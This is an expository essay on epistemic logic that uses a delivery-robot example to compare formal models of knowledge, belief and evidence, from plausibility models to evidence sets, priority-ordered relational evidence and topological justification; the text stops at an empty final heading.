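# Formal models of belief and evidence for AI agents in epistemic logic

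## Worlds, accessibility and plausibility: the basic models of knowledge and belief

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. Logicians write statements such as "the agent knows that the door is locked" in a formal language and work out which follow from which. The agent can be a person, a robot or a program. Jaakko Hintikka laid the foundation in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), where he interpreted both notions in terms of possible worlds. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists now develop the field, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) recounts.

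A formal model of belief and evidence must represent the possibilities the agent has not ruled out, the agent's evidence, and what that evidence leaves undecided. The standard models represent the possibilities precisely but provide very little for representing the evidence.

### Worlds and accessibility

A possible world, or state, is one complete way things might be, as far as the model describes them. Suppose a delivery robot waits at the end of a corridor, and the model only needs to describe whether the door at the other end is locked. Then there are two worlds: u, where the door is unlocked, and l, where it is locked. A second yes-or-no question would make four. A proposition is the set of worlds where a statement is true, so "the door is unlocked" is the set {u}. The list of basic statements is fixed from the outset, which is an idealisation because a standard model cannot represent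 a question that nobody has thought of.

What the agent can tell apart enters through the accessibility relation. For an agent i, w ∼ᵢ v means that i cannot distinguish world w from world v. From the end of the corridor the robot's sensors give the same readings at u and at l, so the relation links the two. It also links every world to itself. It runs in both directions, and it is transitive: if it links w to v and v to x, it links w to x. A relation with these properties is an equivalence relation, and it divides the worlds into separate classes. The class around the actual world is the agent's hypothesis space, the set of worlds it has not ruled out. Knowledge is truth throughout that class:

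Kᵢφ ("agent i knows that φ") is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that w ∼ᵢ v.

The robot's class contains both l and u, so the robot does not know whether the door is locked. It knows that it does not know, because it lacks this knowledge at both worlds.

The resulting logic is called S5. In S5, whatever an agent knows is true. An agent that knows something also knows that it knows it (positive introspection), and an agent that does not know something knows that it does not (negative introspection). Each principle corresponds to a property of the accessibility relation. For instance, whatever an agent knows is true because every world is accessible from itself.

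Logicians traditionally model belief with a second accessibility relation, which has the same form of truth clause but weaker conditions. The usual logic is KD45, which keeps both kinds of introspection but replaces truth with consistency, so a belief may be false but the agent never believes a contradiction. Each world must have at least one world accessible from it, but need not be accessible from itself. Both logics idealise agents as logically omniscient: an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and believes every logical consequence of what it believes.

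Negative introspection is the most contested of these principles. Hintikka rejected it for knowledge. In his view, a situation in which the agent has learned more is possible given what it knows now, but once it has learned more, its earlier situation is no longer possible, so the accessibility relation is not symmetric. Many computer scientists and game theorists still accept the principle because they want to describe agents that reason perfectly about their own information.

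The separate belief relation has a more practical defect, which *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* (van Benthem and Smets, 2015) demonstrates with a two-world model. Suppose the door is locked but the robot believes it is unlocked, so the belief relation leads only to u from both worlds. If the robot then learns for certain that the door is locked, the obvious way to represent this is to delete u. But then no world is accessible from l, so every statement counts as "true at every accessible world". The robot therefore believes every statement, including both that the door is locked and that it is unlocked.

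### Ranking the worlds

The remedy is to give the agent a ranking of the worlds it has not ruled out, so that when the favourite goes there is a next best. Baltag and Smets (2008), in *A Qualitative Theory of Dynamic Interactive Belief Revision*, made such epistemic plausibility models the basis of a general theory of belief change. As van Benthem and Smets define it, a model consists of a set of worlds, an equivalence relation ∼ᵢ for each agent, a plausibility ordering ≤ᵢ for each agent, and a valuation, which assigns to each basic statement the worlds where it is true. Here x ≤ᵢ y means that agent i considers y at least as plausible as x. (Some authors write the order the other way round, with the most plausible worlds at the bottom.) The ordering compares only worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. It is reflexive and transitive, and every non-empty set of worlds within a class has most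 plausible members. Belief is then truth at the top:

Bᵢφ ("agent i believes that φ") is true at w if and only if φ is true at all the most plausible worlds in the ∼ᵢ-class of w.

Suppose the robot ranks u as more plausible than l. The most plausible world it has not ruled out is then u, so it believes that the door is unlocked. It does not know this, because l is still in its class. If the door is in fact locked, the belief is false, which the definition allows. If the robot then learns for certain that the door is locked, it rules out u, l becomes the most plausible world left, and the robot believes that the door is locked while keeping its other beliefs.

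If the robot had ranked the two worlds as equally plausible, both would have been most plausible and it would have had no belief either way. A tie is different from leaving the worlds unranked relative to each other. *Bisimulation and expressivity for conditional belief, degrees of belief, and safe belief* (Andersen, Bolander and colleagues, 2016) defines "most plausible" so that any two worlds in a class are comparable. *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models* (Demey, 2018) uses a weaker definition that allows unranked pairs. Whether unranked pairs are allowed matters once the ranking has to come from evidence, because two pieces of evidence may favour different worlds without settling which piece counts for more.

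Whatever the agent knows it also believes, because what is true throughout the class is true at its top. Since the top is the same from anywhere in the class, the agent always knows what it believes. However, we have to drop the attractive principle that whoever believes something also believes that they know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1986 result of Kraus and Lehmann that knowledge and belief become the same thing if this principle is combined with negative introspection for knowledge, consistency for belief and the step from knowledge to belief. Plausibility models avoid this result because the principle fails in them. For example, the robot believes that the door is unlocked but knows that it does not know this.

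Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, object that plausibility models force positive introspection on belief and so cannot represent an agent that is wrong about its own beliefs. Their example is an employer who claims to believe in gender equality but consistently favours one gender in hiring. On one description, the employer believes that one group is better qualified and falsely believes that they do not believe this.

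### Conditional belief and safe belief

Two further notions also use the plausibility ranking below its top. An agent believes φ conditional on α when φ is true at the most plausible of the α-worlds it has not ruled out. An agent safely believes φ at a world w when φ is true at every world in the same class as w that is at least as plausible as w.

Two worlds are too few to show how these definitions work, so we split the locked world into n, where nobody is around to open the door, and k, where a porter with a key stands beside it. The robot ranks u as most plausible, then n, then k. It can deliver its parcel in u and k, but not in n. It believes that it can deliver, because u is the most plausible world. Conditional on the door being locked, it believes that it cannot, because n is more plausible than k.

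Now suppose that k is the actual world. The robot's belief that it can deliver is true by luck, but it is not safe, because delivery fails in n, which is more plausible than k. If the robot learns that the door is locked, which is true, it will give up its true belief for a false one. A safe belief about the facts survives learning any truth about the facts. Such a truth never rules out the actual world, so the most plausible worlds that remain are at least as plausible as the actual one, and a safe belief holds in all such worlds. This is why Baltag and Smets connect safe belief with the philosopher Keith Lehrer's idea of indefeasible knowledge, which no further truth could overturn.

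Safe belief is always true, like knowledge in S5, but it lacks negative introspection. In the original two-world model, for example, if the door is locked, the robot's belief that it is unlocked is false and therefore unsafe. But the robot cannot detect this, because the same belief would be safe at u, the world it finds more plausible. If all worlds in the class are comparable, an agent that believes something also believes that it safely believes it. This principle of conviction had to be given up for knowledge, but it causes no problems for safe belief.

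Conditional belief is nearly, though not exactly, what the agent would believe if it learned the condition. The exception concerns statements about the agent's own knowledge. "The door is locked and the robot does not know it" may be true until someone says it to the robot, at which point the second half becomes false. For plain facts the match is exact. van Benthem (2007), in *Dynamic logic for belief revision*, proves a general law that reduces, for a factual P and φ, to

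[!P]Bᵢφ ↔ (P → Bᵢ(φ | P)),

where [!P] reads "after P has become known to everyone". The beliefs an agent will have after learning P are already in the model, as its present beliefs conditional on P.

### Hard and soft evidence

Van Benthem distinguishes hard evidence from soft evidence. Hard evidence is certainly true and removes worlds from the hypothesis space. In his card game example, a player who sees the ace of spades on the table comes to know that nobody holds it any more. Soft evidence may mislead, and it supports some worlds without removing the others. A player who sees an opponent smile finds it more likely that the opponent holds a trump. For the robot, an infallible reading from the lock itself would be hard evidence, and a message from a colleague would be soft evidence.

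Whoever builds the model decides whether to treat a source as hard. Van Benthem admits that even the composition of the pack of cards could be in doubt, since somebody might have swapped the king of hearts for a visiting card, but he sets the worry aside as morbid. Such doubt is more reasonable for a machine whose sensors can fail. The formal operation covers only true information. If a faulty lock sensor wrongly reports "unlocked" and the robot's designer has classed its reports as hard, the robot deletes the actual world, and no later message can restore it.

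Soft evidence changes the ranking instead, and can do so in more than one way. What Demey calls a radical upgrade with φ moves every φ-world above every world where φ is false and keeps the order within each group. Van Benthem also describes a more conservative policy that moves only the best φ-worlds to the top and keeps the order of the rest. The table applies each policy to the three-world robot when it receives the message "the door is locked", then adds the hard information that delivery is possible, which removes n.

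| What the robot does with "locked" | Ranking afterwards, best first | Belief after it then learns that delivery is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Treats it as hard | n, k | locked, with a porter |
| Radical upgrade | n, k, u | locked, with a porter |
| Conservative upgrade | n, u, k | unlocked |

After the first message, all three robots believe the same things, but their conditional beliefs differ, so they respond differently to the second message. The conservative robot goes back to believing that the door is unlocked. The radical robot does not, but it still has u in its model and could return to it if told that there was no porter. The robot that treated the first message as hard information has removed u from its model.

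Neither policy can produce simple doubt. In an example from Belardinelli and Zhang, Alice believes that she locked her office, and Bob tells her that it might be open. The sensible response is to suspend judgement. In a plausibility model, this requires the most plausible world where the office is locked and the most plausible world where it is open to be equally plausible. Under the update rule they examine, two worlds are equally plausible after an update only if they were equally plausible before it, so a message can reverse Alice's belief or leave it unchanged, but cannot make her suspend judgement.

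### What the ranking leaves out

The choice between policies ought to depend on how good the evidence is, but these models don't represent the quality of evidence. Two delivery robots might both rank "unlocked" above "locked", one because of a single hurried message from a courier and the other because it has found the door unlocked on a hundred separate mornings. The two-world model represents both robots identically, with the same knowledge and the same beliefs, including conditional beliefs. It would also represent a third robot the same way if its programmer had simply set "unlocked" as the default.

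Now all three robots receive a moderately reliable message that the door is locked. Ideally, the robot with a single report would change its mind and the robot with a hundred mornings of experience would hold firm, at least for now. But a policy that takes only the old ranking and the new message must treat them alike. Under a radical upgrade, all three come to believe the door is locked. Van Benthem and Smets notice the same difficulty in the older theory of belief revision founded by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. In that theory an agent always accepts the latest information, so one new proposition can abruptly override long experience against it.

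Numbers would help with part of this problem, because a ranking shows which world ranks higher but not by how much. Baltag and Smets note that their ordering could be read as a scale of ordinal degrees, like those the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed, but their updates do not use the arithmetic of such degrees. If they did, the hundred mornings could count for more than the one message. However, a number would still only give the total effect of the evidence. If the courier turned out to have had the wrong building in mind, the robot would need to remove the message's contribution and nothing else, which it could do only if it had kept the message.

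Van Benthem and Pacuit (2011) object in *Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief* that in plausibility models "belief is indistinguishable from aggregated best evidence". The plausibility ranking records the result of weighing the evidence, but not the evidence itself. They instead keep each piece of evidence in the model as a set of worlds, including pieces that contradict one another, and derive the agent's beliefs from the collection.

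## Evidence as sets of worlds and as orderings of worlds

In the evidence models of van Benthem and Pacuit, the message that the door is locked is simply the set of worlds where it is locked. A model has the form (W, E, V). W is a non-empty set of worlds, V is a valuation, and E assigns to each world w a collection E(w) of sets of worlds, which are the pieces of evidence the agent has accepted at w. Two constraints apply at every world:

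- ∅ ∉ E(w), so no single piece of evidence contradicts itself.
- W ∈ E(w), so the agent always has the trivial evidence that the actual world is somewhere in the model.

A piece of evidence may be false, meaning that it omits the actual world, and the agent need not know which pieces are false. Two pieces contradict each other when they have no world in common. Accepting a piece of evidence means only taking it into account.

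Most of their work concerns uniform models, in which the agent has the same evidence at every world, so we can write E for a single collection. The agent's hypothesis space is then the whole of W, and it knows whatever is true throughout W. They also assume one agent and finitely many worlds. For the delivery robot's two worlds, u (unlocked) and l (locked), four evidential states are possible:

| Evidence besides W | What the robot has | Belief about the door |
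|---|---|---|
| none | no evidence either way | none |
| {u} | evidence that it is unlocked | unlocked |
| {l} | evidence that it is locked | locked |
| {u} and {l} | evidence both ways | none |

A robot with no evidence and a robot with conflicting evidence both lack a belief, but for different reasons. A plausibility ranking that compares all worlds would represent both cases as a tie.

### From evidence to belief

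The agent has evidence for φ, written □φ, if some set X in E contains only worlds where φ is true. Evidence for a proposition is therefore also evidence for any weaker proposition. Belief is more demanding because it depends on all the evidence together, which may be inconsistent. Van Benthem and Pacuit therefore combine as much of the evidence as consistency allows, in every possible way.

A family of sets has the finite intersection property if any finitely many of its members have a world in common. In a finite model this simply means that the whole family has a world in common. A family of evidence sets with this property is maximal if no other set in E can join it without destroying the property. Then:

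Bφ ("the agent believes that φ") is true if and only if, for every maximal family, φ is true at every world that belongs to all the sets in that family.

In the robot example, the three worlds are u (unlocked), n (locked, nobody around) and k (locked, porter with a key). If the robot receives one message that delivery is possible, {u, k}, and another that the door is locked, {n, k}, these two sets and W form the only maximal family. The only world they share is k, so the robot believes that the porter is there, although neither message was about a porter.

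The same example shows why evidence for p and evidence for q need not give evidence for "p and q". The robot has evidence that delivery is possible and evidence that the door is locked, but no set in E lies inside {k}, so it has no evidence that both are true. The operator □ describes the evidence as it arrived, before any pieces are combined, and some pieces cannot be combined. If the messages were {u} and {n, k}, the robot would have evidence that the door is unlocked and evidence that it is locked, but no world would be in both sets. There would be two maximal families, and the robot would have no belief about the lock.

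Van Benthem and Pacuit also construct an example with four evidence sets in which the agent believes q without any evidence for q. We can read their abstract example as a story about a parcel that the robot is waiting for. The parcel left from the north or the south warehouse, by road or by rail, and arrives today or late. The robot has four reports, and the model contains the six worlds that they mention.

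| Report | Worlds it allows |
|---|---|
| It left from the north, where road parcels arrive today and rail parcels arrive late | north–road–today, north–rail–late |
| It left from the north by road | north–road–today, north–road–late |
| It left from the south, where rail parcels arrive today and road parcels arrive late | south–rail–today, south–road–late |
| It left from the south by rail | south–rail–today, south–rail–late |

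Together with W, the two northern reports form one maximal family and the two southern reports form the other. The northern family leaves only the world north–road–today, and the southern family leaves only south–rail–today. The parcel arrives today in both worlds, so the robot believes it will arrive today, even though each report on its own allows a world where the parcel is late.

The robot believes that the parcel will arrive today, but it would give up this belief if it learned whether the parcel went by road or by rail, whichever the answer. To find its beliefs conditional on road, we restrict every evidence set to the road worlds, drop any that become empty, and form maximal families as before. The northern reports still lead to "today". The southern report that the parcel went by rail drops out, but the one about southern arrival times remains and leads to "late". The robot therefore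 has no belief about the arrival conditional on road, and by the same reasoning it has none conditional on rail.

That cannot happen when a plausibility ranking compares all worlds. Any most plausible world is either a road world or a rail world. If one of them is a road world, then the most plausible road worlds are among the most plausible worlds overall, so the belief survives learning "road". The same holds for rail. The parcel belief is different because it rests on two accounts, at most one of which is right.

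The definition of belief is also cautious because it ignores how many pieces of evidence a maximal family contains. A family is maximal if no more evidence can be added to it. Fifty different pieces of evidence that fit together form one maximal family, and a single piece that contradicts them all forms another, with equal influence. Van Benthem and Pacuit mention a riskier attitude, which accepts φ if it follows from at least one maximal family. An agent with this attitude could accept both that the door is locked and that it is unlocked. Van Benthem and Pacuit suggest looking for definitions between the two extremes.

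### Belief is not definable from evidence alone

Van Benthem and Pacuit use a pair of models to prove that belief cannot be defined as a compound of statements about what the agent has evidence for. To make the models concrete, suppose the robot is looking for a key and the formal language has only two basic statements, "the porter has the key" and "the caretaker has the key".

The two-message model has three worlds: the porter has the key (p), the caretaker has it upstairs (c₁), or the caretaker has it in the basement (c₂). One message allows p and c₁, and the other allows p and c₂. The only world both messages allow is p, so the robot believes the porter has the key. The one-message model has two worlds, p and c, and its single message allows both, so the robot has no belief about who has the key.

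But the models agree on every statement built from the two basic ones with "not", "and", "the robot has evidence that" and "it is true at every world that". Every evidence set in either model contains a porter world and a caretaker world, and the same basic statements are true at c₁ and c₂. So any such statement that is true throughout some evidence set in one model is also true throughout some evidence set in the other. Since the robot's beliefs differ between the models, no statement built this way can define belief. Belief depends on how the evidence sets overlap, which □ can't express because it concerns one set at a time.

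Even when the language includes belief, it cannot express some differences in the evidence. In *Evidence Logic*, van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit compare these two situations with a third, which needs four worlds in our example. One message is that the porter or the caretaker has the key upstairs, and the other is that one of them has it in the basement. The messages agree about the two people but contradict each other about the place. The robot believes that one of the two has the key, as it did after the single message, and no statement about its evidence or beliefs distinguishes this case from the single-message case. Yet we would normally expect agreement between two sources to strengthen the evidence for what they agree on.

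If two messages have exactly the same content, their agreement is also lost from the model, because a collection contains each set only once. In a model whose only worlds are u and l, the robot with the courier's message and the robot with a hundred mornings' experience therefore have the same evidence, W and {u}. Evidence models can distinguish the two robots only if the worlds describe more, for instance the state of the door on each morning.

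### Adding, removing and combining evidence

Evidence models provide a finer set of operations. When the agent receives hard evidence for φ, we also restrict every evidence set to the remaining worlds and drop any set that becomes empty. Van Benthem and Pacuit observe that this update makes three changes at once: the agent accepts φ as evidence, discards evidence against φ, and combines φ with the rest of its evidence. They then study each change separately.

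**Addition.** To add φ, we put the set of φ-worlds into E and change nothing else. The only condition is that φ is true at some world in the model, which need not be the actual one. Suppose the robot's only evidence besides W is {u}, and it adds the message "the door is locked", {n, k}. There are now two maximal families, one whose sets intersect in {u} and one whose sets intersect in {n, k}. The robot stops believing that the door is unlocked but does not start believing that it is locked. Alice needed this simple doubt about her office door, and upgrades of a plausibility ranking could not produce it.

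The effect of addition on belief obeys a general law. For factual φ and ψ, with φ true at some world,

[+φ]Bψ ↔ (B(ψ | φ) ∧ B⁻ᵠψ),

where [+φ] reads "after adding φ". B⁻ᵠψ means that ψ is true wherever a maximal family that is incompatible with φ leads. For hard evidence, only the conditional belief B(ψ | φ) matters. When the agent merely adds φ, the families that contradict φ are still there, and the agent will believe ψ only if they support it too.

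To **remove** the evidence for φ, we delete every set in E that contains only φ-worlds. Van Benthem and Pacuit point out that removal has been hard to define for plausibility models, since it is unclear how to weaken a ranking. A simple example shows why it matters which sets an agent has recorded. Suppose one robot has accepted {u}, "unlocked", and another has accepted both {u} and the weaker {u, k}, "delivery is possible". Both have the same beliefs and have evidence for the same propositions, because {u} already supports everything that {u, k} supports. Now each removes its evidence that the door is unlocked. The first robot is left with only W, while the second still has {u, k} and continues to believe that it can deliver.

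Removing the evidence for a proposition does not always remove the belief in it. The robot that inferred the porter's presence from {u, k} and {n, k} has no single piece of evidence for that conclusion, so this removal deletes nothing and the belief remains. To give up the belief, the robot would have to remove its evidence for "locked" or for "delivery is possible".

Removal also works by content, since the models do not record sources. If the courier's message was about the wrong building, removing the evidence for "unlocked" deletes {u}, even if the robot has also checked the lock itself and got the same result. A model that recorded sources could withdraw the message and keep the robot's own check. Van Benthem and Pacuit say such models are possible but do not develop them.

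**Combination.** An agent can also combine the evidence it already has by adding every non-empty intersection of sets in E, repeating this until nothing new appears. With {u, k} and {n, k}, this adds {k}, so the robot now has explicit evidence for the porter. Its beliefs about the facts stay the same, because the definition of belief already took the combinations into account. After combination, every such belief is supported by at least one piece of evidence. However, having evidence for a claim does not guarantee believing it, because combination does not settle conflicts. A robot with {u} and {n, k} has evidence for each side both before and after combination, and no belief about the lock.

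### The ordering that the evidence induces

We can now derive a ranking from the evidence, where plausibility models had to take one as given. Write E[x] for the pieces of evidence that hold at x, i.e. the sets in E that contain x. The evidence ordering is

x ≤ y if and only if E[x] ⊆ E[y].

So y is at least as well supported as x when all the evidence that holds at x also holds at y. Topologists call this ordering the specialization preorder. It compares sets of evidence by inclusion, not by size. If ninety-nine pieces of evidence hold at x and only one other piece holds at y, the two worlds are unranked. Two worlds are tied when exactly the same evidence holds at both. In the two-world model, u and l are tied if the robot has no evidence about the door, and unranked if it has evidence for each.

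With the messages {u, k} and {n, k}, both messages hold at k and only one holds at each of u and n, so k is strictly above both. Since different messages hold at u and n, those two worlds are unranked relative to each other. Call a world maximal if no world is strictly above it. On every finite uniform model, the agent believes φ if and only if φ is true at every maximal world. Here the only maximal world is k, and the robot's belief in the porter is true there.

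To prove this, suppose x is one of the worlds that the members of a maximal family have in common. Every member of the family holds at x. If any other piece of evidence in E held at x, we could add it to the family, which contradicts maximality, so the family is E[x]. If some y were strictly above x, then E[y] would be a larger family with a world in common, which also contradicts maximality. Hence x is a maximal world. Conversely, take any maximal world x. If we could add another piece of evidence to E[x] and still have a common world y, then y would be strictly above x, which is impossible. So E[x] is a maximal family, and x is one of the worlds its members have in common.

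*Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit, 2018) shows that on finite uniform models, belief is definable in a language that can refer to the ordering. The agent believes φ if from every world we can move to one at least as well supported, above which φ is always true. On infinite models this definition can fail, and an agent may even believe a contradiction, a problem that topological models repair.

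Unranked worlds complicate safe belief, because the definition no longer ensures that an agent keeps a safe belief whatever fact it learns. Suppose k is the actual world and the robot has the evidence {k} and {u}. Only k is at least as well supported as k, so "the door is locked" counts as a safe belief. But u is also maximal, so the robot does not believe that the door is locked. Van Benthem and Pacuit show that, when unranked worlds are allowed, an agent keeps a belief about the facts whatever true information it receives only if the belief is true at every world that is not strictly below the actual one.

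The ordering also loses information needed to predict what an agent will believe after it discards evidence. The robot that has {u, k} and {n, k} has the same ordering as one that has also seen the porter directly, {k}. In both cases k is above u and n, so the robots have the same beliefs and the same conditional beliefs. Suppose the message that delivery is possible turns out to concern another building, and each robot deletes only {u, k}. The first robot is left with {n, k} and believes only that the door is locked. The second still has its direct sighting, so it believes that the porter is there.

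Adding evidence is easier, because the new ordering can be computed from the old one. Van Benthem and colleagues show that adding a set X removes only the links from worlds in X to worlds outside X. An agent that only ever adds evidence could therefore keep the ordering and discard the evidence. An agent that may need to withdraw evidence has to keep the evidence too, because it cannot tell from the ordering which piece of evidence removed a link.

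Van Benthem and Pacuit also describe how to recover evidence from an ordering. They take as evidence every non-empty set that contains, along with any world, all the worlds at least as well supported. They state that applying this to an ordering derived from evidence returns the original evidence plus its consistent intersections, but it can also return unions. For example, if the robot's evidence is {u} and {n}, the recovered collection also contains {u, n}. The recovered collection doesn't distinguish the sets the agent received from those the construction added.

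### Orderings without evidence behind them

In their 2018 paper, van Benthem and colleagues also study more general models, where the ordering and the agent's belief are separate components. These models must meet two conditions. If a piece of evidence holds at x and x ≤ y, it also holds at y. If x is compatible with what the agent believes and x ≤ y, then y is too. The first condition prevents the ordering from contradicting the evidence, but allows it to rank one world above another when the evidence leaves them tied.

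This allows for prejudice, or for a programmer's default setting. In the one-message model of the key, the evidence allows both p and c. If we place p strictly above c by stipulation, the robot believes that the porter has the key, and the model satisfies both conditions.

The formal language cannot express what is wrong with this robot, because no statement in the language distinguishes it from the robot in the two-message model, whose evidence does favour the porter. In both models, every evidence set contains a porter world and a caretaker world, the porter world is strictly above every caretaker world, and the robot believes that the porter has the key. If we match c₁ and c₂ with c, every statement about evidence, belief and the ordering has the same truth value at matching worlds. The representation theorem of van Benthem and colleagues generalises this. Every general model is the image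 of a model, often much larger, in which the evidence alone determines belief and the ordering, under a map that preserves the truth of every statement in the language. The earlier *Evidence Logic* proved a similar theorem for models that add only belief to the evidence.

The theorem lets van Benthem and colleagues prove that their axiom systems are complete by using general models, which are easier to build than evidence collections with the right maximal families. It also shows that a list of everything an agent believes and has evidence for, in this language, is not enough to determine whether the agent's ranking came from evidence. That would require a language that can refer to individual pieces of evidence, or access to the model itself.

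### Evidence that ranks worlds, and evidence that differs in reliability

So far, each piece of evidence either allows a world or excludes it, and all pieces count equally. But a doctor's opinion may rank four possible diagnoses from likely to unlikely, and an allergist's ranking may deserve more trust than an intern's. Baltag and Occhipinti Liberman (2017) model such cases in *Evidence Logics with Relational Evidence*. Each piece of evidence is a preorder R on the worlds, where Rxy means that R ranks y at least as high as x. A second preorder, the priority order, ranks the pieces of evidence by reliability. A fixed rule then merges all the pieces into one ordering of the worlds, and in a finite model the agent believes whatever is true at all the maximal worlds of that ordering.

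The rule must always produce a preorder, which excludes simple majority voting. If three sources rank the robot's worlds u–n–k, n–k–u and k–u–n, then majorities place u above n, n above k, and k above u. Baltag and Occhipinti Liberman concentrate on two rules that avoid such cycles:

- **Intersection:** x ≤ y if and only if Rxy for every piece of evidence R.
- **Lexicographic priority:** x ≤ y if and only if, for every piece of evidence R, either Rxy or some piece with strictly higher priority than R places y strictly above x.

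Under intersection, one world ranks at least as high as another only if every source ranks it that way. Under lexicographic priority, only a more reliable source with a strict preference between the two worlds can overrule another source.

Suppose a locksmith has examined the door and is confident that it is locked, but has no opinion about the porter. The locksmith's ordering ties n and k above u. There is also a rumour that deliveries are getting through, probably because the door is open, or otherwise because someone is there with a key. This gives the ordering u, then k, then n. The table shows the result of merging the two orderings by each rule, with the locksmith given priority in the last column.

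| | Locksmith | Rumour | Intersection | Lexicographic priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u and n | n higher | u higher | unranked | n higher |
| u and k | k higher | u higher | unranked | k higher |
| n and k | tied | k higher | k higher | k higher |
| Maximal worlds | n, k | u | u, k | k |
| Belief | locked | unlocked | delivery is possible | locked, with a porter |

Under intersection, u is unranked relative to both n and k, because the sources conflict about each pair. The locksmith ranks n and k equally, so k ranks above n, as it does in the rumour's ordering. The maximal worlds are therefore u and k. The robot has no belief about the lock, but it believes that it can deliver, because delivery is possible at both worlds.

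With lexicographic priority, the locksmith's strict preferences settle the comparisons with u. The locksmith has no strict preference between n and k, so the rumour's ordering applies there. The merged ordering is k, then n, then u, and the robot believes that the door is locked and the porter is there. A low-priority source therefore still matters where higher-priority sources have no strict preference. If we reversed the priorities, the rumour would settle every comparison, since it leaves no ties, and the robot would believe that the door is unlocked. If the two sources had equal priority, neither could override the other, so the result would be the same as under intersection.

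The older evidence models are a special case. A set X becomes a two-level ordering, with the worlds in X tied at the top and the rest tied below. The intersection of these orderings is the evidence ordering, and Baltag and Occhipinti Liberman prove that, with finitely many pieces of evidence, the translation preserves the truth of every statement in their language. In a finite model, we can also split any ordering into sets. The rumour, for instance, is equivalent to the pair {u} and {u, k}. The priority order is therefore the more important addition, because evidence sets alone have no equivalent to it.

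Van Benthem and Pacuit had already proposed ranking evidence by reliability as a next step, to break stalemates between conflicting pieces. The ranking also clarifies the upgrade policies for plausibility models. Baltag and Occhipinti Liberman define prioritised addition, which gives a new piece of evidence the highest priority. If the new piece is a set X, the result under the lexicographic rule is a radical upgrade with X. An agent that responds to every message with a radical upgrade therefore treats each message as more reliable than all its earlier evidence. This is reasonable for a locksmith's report but not for a rumour. In the relational model, the agent could instead give the rumour the lowest priority. It could also lower the priority of an earlier piece after learning that its source was unreliable, a change that Baltag and Occhipinti Liberman mention but don't work out.

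The model takes the priority order as given. Once the locksmith has priority, the locksmith's strict preference between two worlds prevails over any number of independent witnesses with lower priority. If the witnesses have the same priority as the locksmith, a single disagreement leaves the two worlds unranked. For many weak pieces of evidence to outweigh one strong piece, the evidence needs numerical weights.

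## Topological evidence models: justified belief and defeasible knowledge

Suppose a robot has to estimate how many parcels a depot will ever handle. Its worlds are the natural numbers, one for each possible total. For every n, it has a message that the total is at least n, so its evidence consists of the sets [n, ∞) = {n, n+1, n+2, …}. Whatever the total is, infinitely many of these messages are false. But any finite selection of them is consistent, because a large enough total makes them all true.

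*Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence* (Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of this example. Under van Benthem and Pacuit's definition of belief, the robot believes a contradiction. All the messages together have the finite intersection property, so they form the only maximal family. But no world belongs to every set in that family, since a total of m makes the message "at least m + 1" false. Every statement then counts as believed, including "the total is both even and odd", because there is no common world where it could fail.

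We can't repair the definition by using only finite families, because none of them is maximal. However many messages a finite family contains, we can always add another. Baltag and colleagues therefore stop asking for the strongest evidence and ask only for evidence that is strong enough:

Bφ is true if and only if every finite consistent family of evidence can be extended to one whose common worlds are all φ-worlds.

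Such a family always has a common world, so the agent can never believe a contradiction. When the agent has finitely many pieces of evidence, the new definition agrees with the old one, so the beliefs in our finite examples stay the same.

### Arguments and justifications

Baltag and colleagues give an equivalent version of the new definition that explains more fully why the agent believes something. To state it, they build larger evidential structures from the basic evidence in two steps.

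1. **Combined evidence** is any non-empty intersection of finitely many pieces of basic evidence.
2. An **argument** is any union of pieces of combined evidence. It is an argument for P if it lies inside P.

The arguments, together with the empty set, form a topology. A topology is a family of sets that contains the empty set and the set of all worlds, and is closed under finite intersections and arbitrary unions. Its members are called open sets. A **justification** for P is an argument for P that shares a world with every piece of combined evidence. It is therefore a dense open set, meaning an open set that overlaps every non-empty open set.

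An agent believes P exactly when it has a justification for P. Suppose first that every piece of combined evidence can be strengthened into one that lies inside P. The union of these stronger pieces is an argument for P, and it overlaps every piece of evidence, so it is a justification. Conversely, if U is a justification for P and e is any combined evidence, then U and e overlap in an open set. That open set contains some combined evidence, which is at least as strong as e and lies inside P.

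The example of the parcel from the north or south warehouse shows why we need unions. The two northern reports together leave a single possible world, as do the two southern reports, and the parcel arrives today in both worlds. Neither world is a justification by itself, because the two pairs of reports contradict each other, but the union of the two worlds overlaps every report. The robot therefore has a justification for "today" even though it believes none of the four reports.

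Beliefs are also closed under conjunction. Suppose U justifies P and V justifies Q. For any piece of evidence e, U ∩ e is a non-empty open set, so V overlaps it. U ∩ V therefore overlaps every piece of evidence, so it justifies "P and Q". Baltag and colleagues prove that the resulting logic is exactly KD45, the standard logic of belief.

They also describe belief as truth at "almost all" worlds, where "almost all" depends on the evidence and not on the number of worlds. When the robot has the messages {u, k} and {n, k}, it believes that the porter is there, although this is true at only one of the three worlds. That world counts as "almost all" because it is consistent with every piece of the robot's evidence.

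### Consistent beliefs with no common world

In the depot example, taking intersections and unions adds no new sets, so every argument has the form [n, ∞). Any two arguments overlap, so every argument is a justification. The robot therefore believes P if and only if P is true of all totals from some number onwards. For example, it believes that the total is at least ten, and that it is at least a million. It has no belief about whether the total is even, because every argument contains both even and odd numbers.

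For every n, the robot believes that the total is at least n. Any finite number of its beliefs are consistent, but no world makes all of them true. The robot can be certain that infinitely many of its beliefs are false, although it has a justification for each of them. We also cannot represent its beliefs as what is true at the most plausible worlds, because a larger total is always better supported and there is no largest total.

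The two definitions can give different beliefs even when both give consistent ones. Suppose we add a world where the parcels never stop coming. It is the only world where all the messages are true, so under the old definition the robot believes that the parcels will never stop. Under the new one it doesn't, because any finite selection of messages still allows some finite totals. If the robot also has a message "exactly n" for each finite n, it believes that the total is finite under the new definition but not under the old one.

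An ideal agent that could survey infinitely many messages at once would have good reason to prefer the old verdict in the first of these cases. The topological definition suits an agent that can combine only finitely many messages.

### Evidence, belief, knowledge and certainty

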